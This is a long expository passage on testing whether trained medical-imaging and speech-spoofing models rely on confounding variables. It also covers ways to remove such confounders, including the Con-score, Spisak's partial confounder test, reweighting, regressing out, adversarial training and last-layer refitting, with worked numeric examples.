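When these answers are uncertain, a labelled sample from the population can be used to compare models with and without c directly. For example, if two models disagree on 20% of 400 cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about two percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a seven-point difference, like the one between causal features and all features in the benchmark, but not a 0.3-point difference.

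## How can one test whether a trained model uses the pathway?

Comparing models with and without c requires a second model and labelled cases from the population of interest. Most of the tests below need only data the developers already have, including a record of c. Depending on the test, a positive result shows that the pathway exists in the data, that the model's internal numbers contain information about c, that its predictions depend on c, that it stays accurate without the association, or that its output changes when c changes.

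### Is the pathway in the data?

The simplest test is the one described earlier, in which researchers use the same method to predict c from X and y from c.

Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, did this with a European study that scanned the same young people at ages 14, 19 and 22. They wanted to predict from the scans who would misuse alcohol by 22. They suspected that site and sex were confounders. Risky drinking was more common at the Dublin, London and Nottingham sites than in mainland Europe, and more common among males at most sites. Their check on y and c follows the "same analysis approach" that Kai Görgen and colleagues published in 2018.

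The analysis required five predictions: misuse, sex and site from the scans, and misuse from sex and from site separately. All five were significantly better than chance when compared with 1,000 runs on shuffled labels, so both sex and site were potential confounders.

Using the same method throughout matters because a weaker one can miss a trace of the confounder that the real model would find. When the researchers subtracted the linear effects of sex and site from the brain measurements, their nonlinear models could still predict sex or site in some cases. A linear model might have missed the remaining information.

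This test cannot show that a model uses the pathway. Rane and colleagues then balanced the training data by sex and site. Their models identified binge drinkers among held-out participants with an average balanced accuracy of 73.5% to 78%, depending on the age at the scan. But when they trained models on some sites and tested them on another, accuracy was close to chance. Models did better than chance on participants from Dresden, Mannheim and Hamburg, and reached at most 60% on those from Dublin and Nottingham.

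The models may still have relied on something specific to each site. Alternatively, brain structure and drinking may be related differently in different places, in which case a model could fail at a new site even if it didn't use site to make predictions. The number of participants, the share of misusers and the sex ratio at each site did not explain the pattern.

### Does the last layer carry c in the direction that the model uses?

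The next group of tests looks inside the model. A neural network reduces each scan to a short list of numbers, h, and its output layer computes a weighted sum of them. If the network relies on c, then h should contain c, and the weights that best recover c from h should resemble the weights that produce the prediction. In their 2024 paper on brain scans, Rane and colleagues combine these two requirements in the Con-score (short for "concept encoding"):

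Con(c) = R² × |cos θ|

R² measures how well a linear model predicts c from h, and θ is the angle between that model's weights and the output layer's weights. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose that h has two numbers and the output layer gives them the weights 3 and 4. If the best weights for c are 4 and 3, the cosine is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

and with an R² of 0.5 the score is 0.48. If the best weights for c are 4 and −3, the cosine is 0 and so is the score. In that case, someone could read c from the last layer just as well, but the network's output does not move in the direction of c.

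Rane and colleagues computed the score for eight variables in each of their UK Biobank networks. Besides the score of 0.35 for sex in the alcohol network, they found 0.18 for total brain volume in the network that classified sex. Age had the highest score, 0.30, in a third network, which predicted how long people take to complete a trail-making test, in which they connect points in order.

The trail-making network's score of 0.30 means that age was fairly easy to read from its last layer, in roughly the direction that the network used. These scores do not measure what share of a model's accuracy comes from c. The trail-making network had an R² of only 6.6%, so its predictions were poor whatever they were based on.

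### Two ways the Con-score can mislead

The score can be well above zero for a model that ignores c. In the earlier worked example with ρ = 0.9, the real signal s agrees with the outcome 80% of the time and c agrees with it 90% of the time. The two signals therefore agree with each other in

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of cases. Take a model whose last layer contains only s. Its weights for c and for the output have to lie along the same line, because there is only one number to weight, so |cos θ| is 1. An agreement of 74% between two evenly split variables is a correlation of 0.48, which gives an R² of 0.23. The Con-score is then 0.23 (with the ordinary R², rather than the version that Rane and colleagues use for categories), although changing c would never change the prediction.

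It can also be zero for a model whose output follows c. The calculation with the weights 3 and 4 treats the two numbers in h as uncorrelated and equally variable. If the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, the weights (3, 4) and (4, −3) are still at right angles. But the covariance between the output and the predicted value of c is now

3 × 4 × 4 + 4 × (−3) × 1 = 36

which is a correlation of 0.58. Rescaling the numbers in h so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance before computing the angle would avoid this.

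The MICCAI reviewers raised broader objections, which appear with the paper on the conference's website. One recommended a strong rejection and did not change that view. This reviewer found the experiments too simple, wanted a comparison with existing measures of bias, and objected that the score works only for recorded confounders. The reviewer wrote that a practitioner wants to know the overall effect: "Is 1% of my prediction due to confounding, or 90%?"

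The same reviewer asked how a mediator or M-bias would affect the score. In M-bias, c shares one hidden cause with the input and a different one with the outcome. It is therefore associated with both but causes neither, and adjusting for it creates an association instead of removing one. A second reviewer pointed out that a high score might indicate a crucial feature and asked for the word "potential" in the title.

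Rane and colleagues conceded the main point, replying that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be a confounder. They seem right that it is not sufficient, but the example with unequal variances suggests that it is necessary only if h has been rescaled.

A third reviewer, who favoured acceptance, suggested checking whether the alcohol network misses an unusually large share of the women who drink heavily, which would come closer to measuring harm. The senior reviewers were also divided. Two championed the paper because the tool is easy to use and could reveal problems early, and one recommended rejection because the score seemed to reflect only "a vague concept of association".

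### Do the predictions depend on c beyond the outcome?

The model that uses only s shows why a correlation between c and the predictions is weak evidence. If c is related to the outcome, any accurate model will make predictions that are related to c. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, therefore tests whether the predictions ŷ depend on c among cases with the same outcome. The hypothesis of no confounding is

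ŷ ⊥ c | y

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among ill patients in the worked example, s is positive 80% of the time for either value of c, so a model that uses s alone satisfies the condition. The model that follows c violates it, because it calls ill patients with c = 1 ill and ill patients with c = 0 healthy.

Spisak's partial confounder test has three steps:

1. Estimate how c depends on y.
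2. Shuffle the values of c many times, favouring arrangements that preserve this dependence. The shuffled copies are related to the outcome as c is, but have no further connection with the predictions.
3. Calculate R² between the predictions and the real c, and between the predictions and each copy. The p-value is the share of copies whose R² is at least as high as the real one.

For the model that uses s alone, R² is about 0.23 with either the real c or a typical copy, so the test does not detect any use of c. For the model that follows c, R² is 1 with the real c. A copy agrees with the real c in only 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so R² with a copy is about 0.41, clearly below the value with the real c.

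The test needs only three columns of data (y, ŷ and c) and no retraining. Unlike simpler methods, it makes no assumptions about the distribution of the predictions. In Spisak's simulations, a partial rank correlation gave too many false positives when the data were even slightly non-normal or nonlinear. His test kept the false positive rate near the intended 5% except when the data were extremely skewed.

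The test was also sensitive. With 1,000 cases, it detected a confounder that contributed about 4% of the variance in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 cases, the confounder had to contribute about 12% for the test to detect it in 75% to 98% of simulations.

Spisak applied the test to two models that used functional connectivity from brain scans. One predicted fluid intelligence in 999 healthy people, and the other predicted autism diagnoses in 866 people from many imaging centres.

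| Outcome | Potential confounder c | R², c and outcome | R², c and predictions | R², outcome and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Phase of data collection | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Fluid intelligence | Age group | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.095 |
| Autism diagnosis | Imaging centre | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.126 |
| Autism diagnosis | Head movement | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.126 |

The test rejected the hypothesis of no confounding in all four cases (p < 0.0001). A rough calculation supports this result. If the predictions depended on c only through the outcome, and all the relations were linear, the R² between c and the predictions would be the product of the other two R² values. For the phase of data collection, that product is about 0.003 (0.032 × 0.095), but the measured value was 0.071.

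Phase of data collection is an unexpected confounder, since the date of a scan doesn't affect a participant's intelligence. Spisak suggests that recruitment may have changed as the project became better known. For autism, the predicted probabilities were very inaccurate at several centres. Depending on the threshold doctors chose, the model might have classified every participant from Carnegie Mellon University as not autistic.

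A p-value does not measure the size of the problem, and with enough data the test will detect dependence too weak to matter. Spisak also describes a full confounder test of the hypothesis ŷ ⊥ y | c, which checks whether c could account for all of the model's success. He considers it less useful in practice, but it is closer to what a hospital would want to know before paying for scans.

### Why the right independence test depends on causal direction

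Spisak's condition suits cases where the outcome causes the real signal in the input, as when a disease leaves signs in a scan. It can give a false alarm when the input causes the outcome.

Suppose readers vote on whether a book review is helpful, and their votes depend on whether it is detailed (s) and whether it is favourable (c). The two properties are unrelated, and each holds for half of the reviews. Readers find 90% of the reviews with both properties helpful, 50% of those with only one, and 10% of those with neither. A model that predicts votes from s alone does not use c, and its predictions are unrelated to c across all reviews.

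Among the helpful reviews, however, the proportion that are detailed is

- 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64% of the favourable ones, and
- 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83% of the unfavourable ones.

The model therefore predicts "helpful" more often for the unfavourable reviews in this group, and with enough data the partial confounder test will indicate confounding. The vote is a collider here, so conditioning on it creates an association between detail and favourability. The appropriate condition for this model is unconditional independence, ŷ ⊥ c, which is misleading in the medical example.

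A yes-or-no diagnosis can cause a related problem, because it hides differences in severity that may be related to c. If one hospital's pneumonia patients are more seriously ill than another's, a model that uses only the lungs will give them higher scores, and its predictions will depend on the hospital even among people with pneumonia. Using a measure of severity as y, where one exists, would reduce the problem.

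### Does performance survive without the association?

Researchers can measure how well the model does on cases where c is unrelated to the outcome, instead of testing for dependence. Matching and stratification, which exposed the confounders in the hip fracture and cancer models, work this way. They are hard to apply to a continuous variable such as age, because few people have exactly the same value.

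Chyzhyk and colleagues developed confound-isolating cross-validation for this case. Their algorithm starts with the whole dataset and repeatedly discards four people, until a fifth of the dataset remains as the test set. The people it discards are most likely to have combinations of c and y that are more common than they would be if the two were unrelated. The quantity that it tries to reduce is the mutual information between y and c,

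E[log (p(y, c) / (p(y) p(c)))]

which is zero when they are independent. Everyone outside the test set goes into the training set, and the researchers repeat the procedure to obtain several different test sets.

In one dataset, the correlation between age and fluid intelligence went from −0.67 to −0.17 after the algorithm had discarded half of the participants, and it was close to zero in the final test set. The scans then predicted intelligence little or no better than chance. The same procedure gave different results for other tasks. The table shows the average size of the errors, in years for age and on the dataset's own scale for income.

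| Outcome | c | Ordinary test sets | Test sets with c isolated | Shuffled labels, c isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (626 people aged 18 to 88) | Head movement | 6.17 | 6.49 | 15.21 |
| Age (9,302 people aged 40 to 70) | Head movement | 4.82 | 5.08 | 7.26 |
| Income (8,556 people) | Qualifications | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Older people move more in the scanner, so a model could estimate age from how blurred the images are. But the errors hardly increased when movement no longer indicated age, so the models must have used something else in the scans. The results for income, which the model predicted from social characteristics and mental health, varied so much between test sets that they were indistinguishable from chance.

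This method can exaggerate the problem, because taking an unconfounded test set out of a confounded dataset leaves the training set more confounded than the original sample. In the worked example with ρ = 0.9, a sample of 1,000 people includes 100 for whom c and y disagree. A balanced test set of 200 people would use all 100 of them, so c would match y for every person in the training set. A model that failed this test might have done better if trained on the original sample. With a balanced test set of 40 people, c would match y for about 92% of the training set, which is close to the original 90%, but the accuracy estimate would be much less precise.

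If c and y are very closely related, the algorithm may have to choose nearly the same people for every test set, so Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend checking how much the test sets overlap. In their brain-scan experiments, two test sets shared 27% to 36% of their members on average, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They also advise isolating only the most important confounder, because isolating several at once takes far more data.

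### Restricted permutations

Another way to separate the contributions of c and the real signal is to destroy the signal and keep c. Chaibub Neto does this by shuffling the outcomes only among people with the same value of c. Suppose 4 of 7 men and 2 of 9 women in a study are ill. After the shuffle, 4 men and 2 women are still labelled ill, but they are chosen at random. Gender predicts the labels as well as before, while anything in the features that reflects the illness itself is no longer connected with them.

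The researcher then trains and tests a new model on the shuffled data, and repeats this many times. The results show how well the algorithm can predict from c alone. If the original model beats nearly all of the new models, it has learned something about the illness. If the new models' average performance is well above chance, the algorithm can exploit c.

In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, the confounder had a correlation of 0.8 with the disease, and the disease also affected the features. The classifier trained on the real labels had an AUC of about 0.98, while those trained on shuffled labels had AUCs close to 0.9. The confounder could account for most of the performance, but the classifier had also learned about the disease. In the simulation described earlier, where the disease did not affect the features, the classifier's AUC was typical of those obtained with shuffled labels (p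 = 0.59).

For covariance, a simple measure of association, he proves that the subtraction is exact:

pCov(X, Y | C) = Cov(X, Y) − E[Cov(X, Y*)]

The left side is the partial covariance, the association that remains after accounting for C, and Y* is the shuffled outcome. This works because the total covariance is the sum of the average covariance within groups and the covariance between groups, and the shuffle removes only the within-group part. If C is continuous, the researcher has to divide it into groups, and groups that are too broad will hide some of the confounding.

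The AUC of a trained model is not a covariance. Chaibub Neto later reported in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) that the method can give biased estimates of how much a confounder contributes, and proposed a test based on causal reasoning to replace it.

The worked example suggests one way these tests can go wrong. With ρ = 0.7, the model's answers always follow s, so c contributes nothing to its accuracy of 80%. After restricted shuffling, s no longer helps, and a new model will learn to follow c, with an accuracy of 70%. The 20 points it gains over guessing (50%) measure what the new model can do with c, and would overstate c's contribution to the original model's accuracy.

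This weakens one earlier result, because Chaibub Neto and colleagues used permutations to estimate how much age and gender contributed to their Parkinson's classifiers. Age and gender probably did contribute, but how much is uncertain. Spisak adds that such permutations do not reliably control false alarms, and that retraining a large model many times may be impractical.

### Does changing c change the output?

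The most direct way to test whether a model uses c is to change c in the input, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes. The test should record probabilities as well as answers, because in the worked example with ρ = 0.7, changing c affects only the probabilities.

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, apply the idea to software that distinguishes recordings of real people from synthetic speech. They divide the influences on a recording into three kinds:

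- **Intrinsic artefacts** are traces that speech synthesis leaves in the sound however developers set it up. A detector should learn these.
- **Idiosyncratic artefacts** come from choices made in producing a particular collection, such as how much silence precedes the speech.
- **Exogenous factors**, such as telephone compression, affect real and synthetic speech alike.

A detector has a "confounded shortcut dependency" if an idiosyncratic artefact is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation encodes that artefact beyond what intrinsic artefacts explain. This definition is meant to separate two reasons a detector might fail on new recordings. Noise on a telephone line will make almost any detector worse, including one that learned the right features, whereas changing the silence in a recording should affect only a detector that relied on it.

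Testing the first condition requires only the data. Rubio and colleagues measured how much the distributions of eleven acoustic properties differed between real and synthetic speech. In a widely used collection from 2019, the properties related to silence separated the two classes well in both the training and the test recordings. They separated the classes much less well in the 2021 test recordings, and hardly at all in the test recordings of a later collection, whose creators had trimmed the silence. The later collection's training recordings still had the imbalance, so adding them to the 2019 data strengthened the association between silence and class.

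For the second condition, the researchers altered the test recordings. They added four seconds of silence or noise at the beginning or end, removed bands of frequencies, added background noise, or changed the volume. They then calculated the relative increase in the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two types of error:

δ = (cost after the change − original cost) / original cost

For one detector tested on the 2019 collection, padding either end of a recording with silence or noise increased the cost by 43 to 66 times its original value. Background noise increased it by at most about 5 times, and changes in volume by about 0.2 times or less. Removing one band of frequencies increased it by 14 to 33 times, but Rubio and colleagues consider that result ambiguous because the missing frequencies may have contained intrinsic artefacts. They regard the padding result as much cleaner evidence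 of a shortcut because padding leaves the speech intact.

These ratios partly reflect how accurate the detector was originally. Its cost started at only 0.004, and the largest increase brought it to roughly 0.27. A less accurate detector started at 0.109, and when the researchers padded only the synthetic recordings, its cost rose by at most 1.4 times the original value, to about 0.27. The two detectors therefore reached about the same cost, although the ratios make the first seem far more dependent on silence.

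Padding may also change more than the silence, for two reasons. First, the detectors take an input of about four seconds. If the software keeps only the first four seconds of a recording that now begins with four seconds of silence, almost no speech is left to classify. Padding at the end avoids this problem, but it also greatly raised the first detector's cost. Second, at either end, four seconds is much longer than the silences in the training data, so a detector might fail because the recording is unlike anything it has learned from. Exchanging the silences of real and synthetic recordings would be a fairer test because it would keep every duration within the range found in training.

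This kind of test requires changing c alone. Engineers can edit the silence in a recording, but researchers who suspect that c is age or sex have to rely on the statistical tests.

### When nobody recorded c

Almost all of these tests require developers to already suspect a particular confounder. Developers who don't often use attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a prediction. A map that highlights a hospital's watermark seems to reveal the confounder without anyone having to think of it first.

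The evidence for these attribution maps is poor. In networks that classified watermarked photographs of cats and dogs, Clark and colleagues found that attribution depends on how salient a feature is rather than how much information it carries about the task. A map may therefore highlight a watermark whether or not it helped the network tell cats from dogs. A better test is to remove the watermark and check whether the prediction changes.

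Attribution has a different weakness when the inputs are measurements instead of pixels. In the study of adolescent drinking, Rane and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the input features. They cautioned that if several features are correlated, a model may use only some of them, so the ranking can depend on which ones it happened to use. They listed a brain feature as important only if its score was at least twice the average in six of seven training runs. This protects against chance, but a feature that consistently reflects a confounder would also meet the criterion.

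Chyzhyk and colleagues state that their method does not help with confounders that nobody has identified. DECAT, which looks for unstable predictions without needing a named confounder, gave mixed results on breast cancers.

Administrative records offer a partial solution because they can stand in for causes that nobody measured. They often include the date of a scan, the machine's serial number and the order of recruitment, even if nobody considered these relevant. For example, the phase of data collection in Spisak's study may reflect changes in who volunteered. Applying the partial confounder test to every such column takes little computation because it requires no retraining, but testing many columns will produce some false alarms unless the researcher sets a stricter threshold.

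The variable may also be measured later, in someone else's data. Spisak notes that his test works on any sample for which the outcome, the predictions and c are known. He trained an autism model at one centre and tested its predictions at another, where he could also check whether they depended on fluid intelligence. A hospital that adopts a model can likewise test for dependence on variables that the original developers never collected.

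## Can the pathway be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can break the alternative pathway X ↤ c ↦ y at either of its two links. Matching and reweighting change the training sample so that the confounder c no longer predicts y. Regressing out, adversarial training and disentangling change the input, or a network's internal representation of it, so that the model can no longer infer c from X. Each method has a drawback, usually the loss of data or real signal, and nearly all of them require a record of c.

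### Matching and reweighting

To match a sample, developers train only on a subset of people in which c has the same distribution at every value of the outcome. In the worked example with ρ = 0.9, c agrees with the outcome for 900 of 1,000 people and disagrees for the other 100. The matched sample can keep all 100 people whose c disagrees but only 100 of those whose c agrees, so matching discards 800 people. Rao and colleagues add that matching becomes much harder with several confounders or with a continuous outcome such as a test score.

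Reweighting keeps everyone but makes the rare cases count for more. The weights come from the risk in the population of interest, which is what developers want to minimise:

R_T(f) = Σ ℓ(f(X), y) × P_T(X, c, y)

where the sum runs over all possible cases. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_S(X, c, y) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over the training distribution:

R_T(f) = Σ [P_T(X, c, y) / P_S(X, c, y)] × ℓ(f(X), y) × P_S(X, c, y)

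The ratio in brackets is the weight that each training case should have. Nobody could estimate it directly for brain scans, which had 157,026 measurements each in one of Rao and colleagues' datasets. They therefore split it into two factors:

[P_T(X | c, y) / P_S(X | c, y)] × [P_T(c, y) / P_S(c, y)]

and assume that the first factor is 1, so that people with the same c and the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs in both populations. The weight is then

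w = P_T(c, y) / P_S(c, y)

which involves only two variables. If c and y are unrelated in the population of interest, and each is as common there as in training, the weight simplifies further to P_S(y) / P_S(y | c). Developers can estimate this from the training sample alone.

In the worked example, suppose c is unrelated to y in use. Each of the four combinations of c and y then has probability 0.25 in use. In training, the two agreeing combinations have probability 0.45 each and the two disagreeing ones 0.05 each. The weights are 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 and 0.25/0.05 = 5, so the 900 agreeing people count as 500, and so do the 100 disagreeing people. The best rule on the weighted sample follows the real signal s and is 80% accurate in use instead of 50%.

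The cost is precision, because half of the total weight now rests on 100 people. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an average of the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

When c and y are each evenly split, this is 4ρ(1 − ρ) of the original sample, while matching keeps 2(1 − ρ) of it.

| Agreement of c and y in training | Weight, agreeing cases | Weight, disagreeing cases | Effective sample after reweighting | Sample left after matching |
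|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.71 | 1.67 | 84% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 36% | 20% |
| 98% | 0.51 | 25 | 8% | 4% |
| 100% | 0.50 | undefined | none | none |

The assumption may fail when hospitals replace their scanners. Weights cannot correct for this because they change only how much each patient counts, not what the scans look like.

Developers also have to know, or guess, how c and y are related in the population of interest. If the association there is still above the break-even point calculated earlier, balancing the sample lowers accuracy.

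### Why reweighting did not help with brain scans

Rao and colleagues tested reweighting on the two tasks described earlier, predicting dementia test scores, with gender as the confounder, and predicting age, with scanning site as the confounder. For the test scores, they selected 400 people among whom gender and score were unrelated and split them in half. They drew four biased training samples of 100 people from each half and tested the models on the other half. The age models used 272 people and training samples of 80.

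Across the two tasks, no correction method, including reweighting and regressing out the confounder, predicted more accurately than a baseline that ignored the confounder. Models trained on unbiased samples were more accurate, so the bias did reduce accuracy and the corrections failed to restore it.

The weighting assumption holds here because the researchers chose people for the biased samples using only the outcome and the confounder, so a failure of that assumption cannot explain this result. The small sample size is a more likely explanation. Data from 100 people, with over 150,000 measurements each, give a model little information to learn from, and reweighting reduces that information further.

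The weights may also have been inaccurate. Rao and colleagues estimated them by fitting something close to a normal distribution to the outcome, but the median score on the dementia test was 28 out of 30, so the distribution must have been lopsided. The experiment is therefore good evidence that we shouldn't expect much from these corrections in a small imaging study, but weak evidence about larger ones.

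### Regressing c out of the input

To regress c out, researchers fit a straight line that predicts each input feature from c, and subtract the prediction:

X_adjusted = X − (a + b × c)

One approach is to remove the effect of the confounder c from the scans and train the model on what remains. If c is gender, the aim is to make the scans look as if everyone had the same gender. Doctors must also know c for every new patient, because the new scans need the same adjustment.

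The method removes some of the signal for y when c and y are associated in the sample, which is when developers want to use it. Suppose, as before, that healthy brains have a volume of 1,200 ml in women and 1,300 ml in men, and that a disease shrinks either by 20 ml. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, 90% of the men and 10% of the women are ill. The average volume is then 1,282 ml for men and 1,198 ml for women. Subtracting these averages gives −2 ml for a man with the disease, who is the typical patient, and +2 ml for a healthy woman, who is the typical control. The 20 ml difference that the disease causes has shrunk to 4 ml, which ordinary variation between people would hide.

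The subtraction removed part of the disease's effect because most of the men were ill. Fitting the line to healthy people only, as researchers often do in Alzheimer's studies, avoids this. The averages are then 1,300 ml and 1,200 ml, and the adjusted volume is −20 ml for every patient and 0 for every healthy person. Rao and colleagues give a different reason for this practice, that gender may affect diseased brains differently. They did not use it themselves because it requires assuming how the confounder's effect varies with the outcome. It also needs enough healthy men, who are rare in this sample.

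### How regressing out can add the confounder

Regressing out can even put c into features that did not contain it, which Hamdan and colleagues called confound leakage in 2023. For example, a yes-or-no feature present in 50 of 100 men and 52 of 100 women reveals almost nothing about gender. Regressing gender out subtracts 0.50 from every man's value and 0.52 from every woman's. The men now have values of −0.50 and 0.50, and the women −0.52 and 0.48, so the value alone reveals gender.

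Each of these four values occurs in one gender only, so the adjusted feature identifies gender perfectly. A linear model cannot use this information, because the adjusted values have no linear relation with gender, but a decision tree can, because it can split between 0.48 and 0.50. If gender is associated with the outcome, the tree will predict the outcome better than it did before the adjustment. Testing on held-out data will not reveal the problem, because those data have gone through the same adjustment.

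Developers can check for leakage by shuffling each feature among participants before the adjustment. Shuffling destroys any real signal, so if a model still predicts the outcome, its information must come from the adjustment.

### Adversarial training and disentangling

Developers can try to remove c while a neural network is learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several ways to do this. In all of them, an encoder converts each image into four numbers, and simple classifiers make predictions from those numbers.

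In adversarial training, one classifier predicts y and another predicts c from the same four numbers. Each classifier learns to do its own job well, but the encoder learns to minimise

loss for y − λ × loss for c

so it gains by making c hard to predict. The number λ sets how much this matters compared with predicting y.

Disentangling instead represents c separately. Two of the four numbers are trained to predict y and the other two to predict c, with a penalty to discourage dependence between the pairs. Müller and Berens tried three penalties: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The first two measure dependence and are zero only if the pairs are independent. MMD measures whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution.

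All of these methods need labels for c during training, but not afterwards. If c and the outcome y agree in 95% of the training images, an accurate guess at y is usually an accurate guess at c as well, so training a model to hide c also trains it to hide y. Rebalancing the data first removes this conflict.

### A comparison on medical images

Müller and Berens trained networks on two tasks. One was detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with patients' sex as the confounder. The other was detecting deposits under the retina in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the confounder. The confounder matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the images in the test sets below. Rebalancing, a form of reweighting, means repeating images of the rare combinations. The fourth column shows how accurately a separate classifier could infer sex from the numbers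 meant for the diagnosis, where 50% is chance.

| Method | AUC, X-rays | AUC, eye scans | Sex inferred, X-rays | Training time, X-rays (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial and rebalancing | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
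| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

Rebalancing alone accounts for most of the improvement. Müller and Berens conclude that combining it with distance correlation works better, but on the X-rays the combination was ahead by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. On the eye scans it was ahead by 0.08, but the results for rebalancing alone varied by about 0.09 from run to run.

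The X-ray results also illustrate the difference between encoding a confounder and using it. After rebalancing, sex could still be predicted from the network's internal values with 67% accuracy. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 54%, close to chance, but the AUC hardly changed.

MMD did poorly at removing the confounder. Müller and Berens think this may be because MMD is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that two identical sets of numbers have the same distribution, so MMD gives them almost no penalty even though each completely determines the other.

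On X-rays where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, rebalancing to remove the confounder raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.88. But none of the test sets had the same 95% association as the training data, so the benchmark does not measure how much removing the confounder reduces performance when that association persists.

The benefit also depended on the strength of the association. In a third task, classifying handwritten digits with line thickness as the confounder, corrections brought no substantial gain until the association exceeded 85%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped when it was between 70% and 85%.

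### Why uncorrelated predictions can still be biased

Many of these methods try to make a model's predictions unrelated to c. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this can both leave some of the bias in place and discard real signal. They assume that the input and c make separate contributions to the outcome, which add up:

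E[y | X, c] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_c(c)

The direct effect f_X is what the input itself contributes. If c influences the input, part of this direct effect reflects c. For example, age shrinks the brain, and shrinkage may in turn impair memory. Pfeuffer and colleagues call this part the mediated effect, and what is left after subtracting it the residual effect:

residual effect = f_X(X) − E[f_X(X) | c]

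A model that never receives c learns neither of these. It learns

f_X(X) + E[f_c(c) | X]

because it uses the input to guess c, and adds what c would contribute. Statisticians know the second term as omitted variable bias.

An invented example shows the difference. Let c be a person's age and X the shrinkage of their brain, both measured from the average. Shrinkage is X = c + e, where e is the part unrelated to age. The variables c and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. A score for memory problems is y = X + c + noise, so age worsens memory both through shrinkage and in other ways.

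Given only X, the best guess of c is X/2, so an ordinary model predicts 1.5X. We can make its predictions unrelated to age by subtracting the average prediction at each age, 1.5c, which leaves 1.5e. But when two people of the same age differ by 1 in shrinkage, their expected scores differ by 1, while the corrected model predicts a difference of 1.5. The correction leaves this bias in place and removes the information that shrinkage carries about older people's memory.

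The table gives the mean squared error of each prediction, leaving out the noise, which adds the same amount to every entry. In the last column, age affects memory only through shrinkage.

| Prediction | Error if age keeps its separate effect | Error if the separate effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 1.5X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary model made unrelated to age, 1.5e | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Residual effect, e | 4 | 1 |
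| Direct effect, X | 1 | 0 |
| Shrinkage and age, X + c | 0 | 1 |

Making the predictions unrelated to age gives the largest error in both columns. The direct effect, an unbiased estimate of what the scan contributes, predicts best if the separate effect of age disappears, but predicts worse than the biased model if that effect persists.

The residual effect, e, is still enough for comparing people with others of their own age. Pfeuffer and colleagues also note that the mediated part may be an unwanted bias when fairness is a concern.

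Their proof about subtraction applies to predictions from a trained model. They group regressing out with subtraction, but in a linear model it works better if researchers do it before training. The model then receives only e and learns the correct slope of 1.

The problem is harder for adversarial training because its predictions can depend only on X. In this example, every prediction that varies linearly with X is correlated with age, so a linear model could avoid the correlation only by giving everyone the same score. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove more generally that the result of adversarial training differs from both the direct and the residual effect whenever part of the input's effect is mediated.

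This is consistent with the good results on medical images. Predictions of 1.5e rank patients exactly as predictions of e do, so they have the same AUC. The most successful methods on those images also either included rebalancing or separated the confounder from the diagnosis without losing much shared signal.

### Refitting the last layer

Pfeuffer and colleagues propose to estimate the direct effect by bringing c into the model. Adding c as an input and training everything together is unreliable, because a large network can reproduce the effect of c from the training images and nothing in the data determines how to divide the credit. Their method has four steps:

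1. Train a network without c on part of the data.
2. Keep everything except its last layer, and refit that layer on the other part with c as an additional input. A penalty on large weights keeps the fit stable.
3. Exchange the two parts, repeat, and average the two models, so that all the data contribute to both steps.
4. To predict for a new patient, average the model's predictions over the values of c in the training sample, or in the population of interest if its distribution is known.

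In simulations, the method's estimate approached the true direct effect as the sample grew, however strongly c affected the outcome. Networks without c had a bias that more data did not reduce.

The researchers also tested the new method on UK Biobank brain scans, with high alcohol consumption as the outcome. They resampled the participants so that drinking was associated with both sex and age in training, and treated sex as the signal and age as the confounder. On test data where age was unrelated to drinking, an uncorrected network had an AUC of about 0.62, compared with 0.70 for one trained on data balanced by age. The new method recovered most of the difference, but only when the researchers trained the network on one group of participants and refitted its last layer on another.

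This shows that the method can remove one demographic variable and leave another, but not that it can find the effects of alcohol on the brain. When Pfeuffer and colleagues controlled for sex as well, most of the predictive power disappeared, as they expected. On these scans, they compared the uncorrected network only with variants of their own method, so it is unclear whether simple rebalancing would have worked just as well.

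The method depends on measuring c accurately. If the record of c is noisy, some of the bias remains however large the sample is. The estimate also improves more slowly as the input reveals c more clearly, and it does not converge on the direct effect if the image encodes c perfectly.

### When c and the outcome almost always agree

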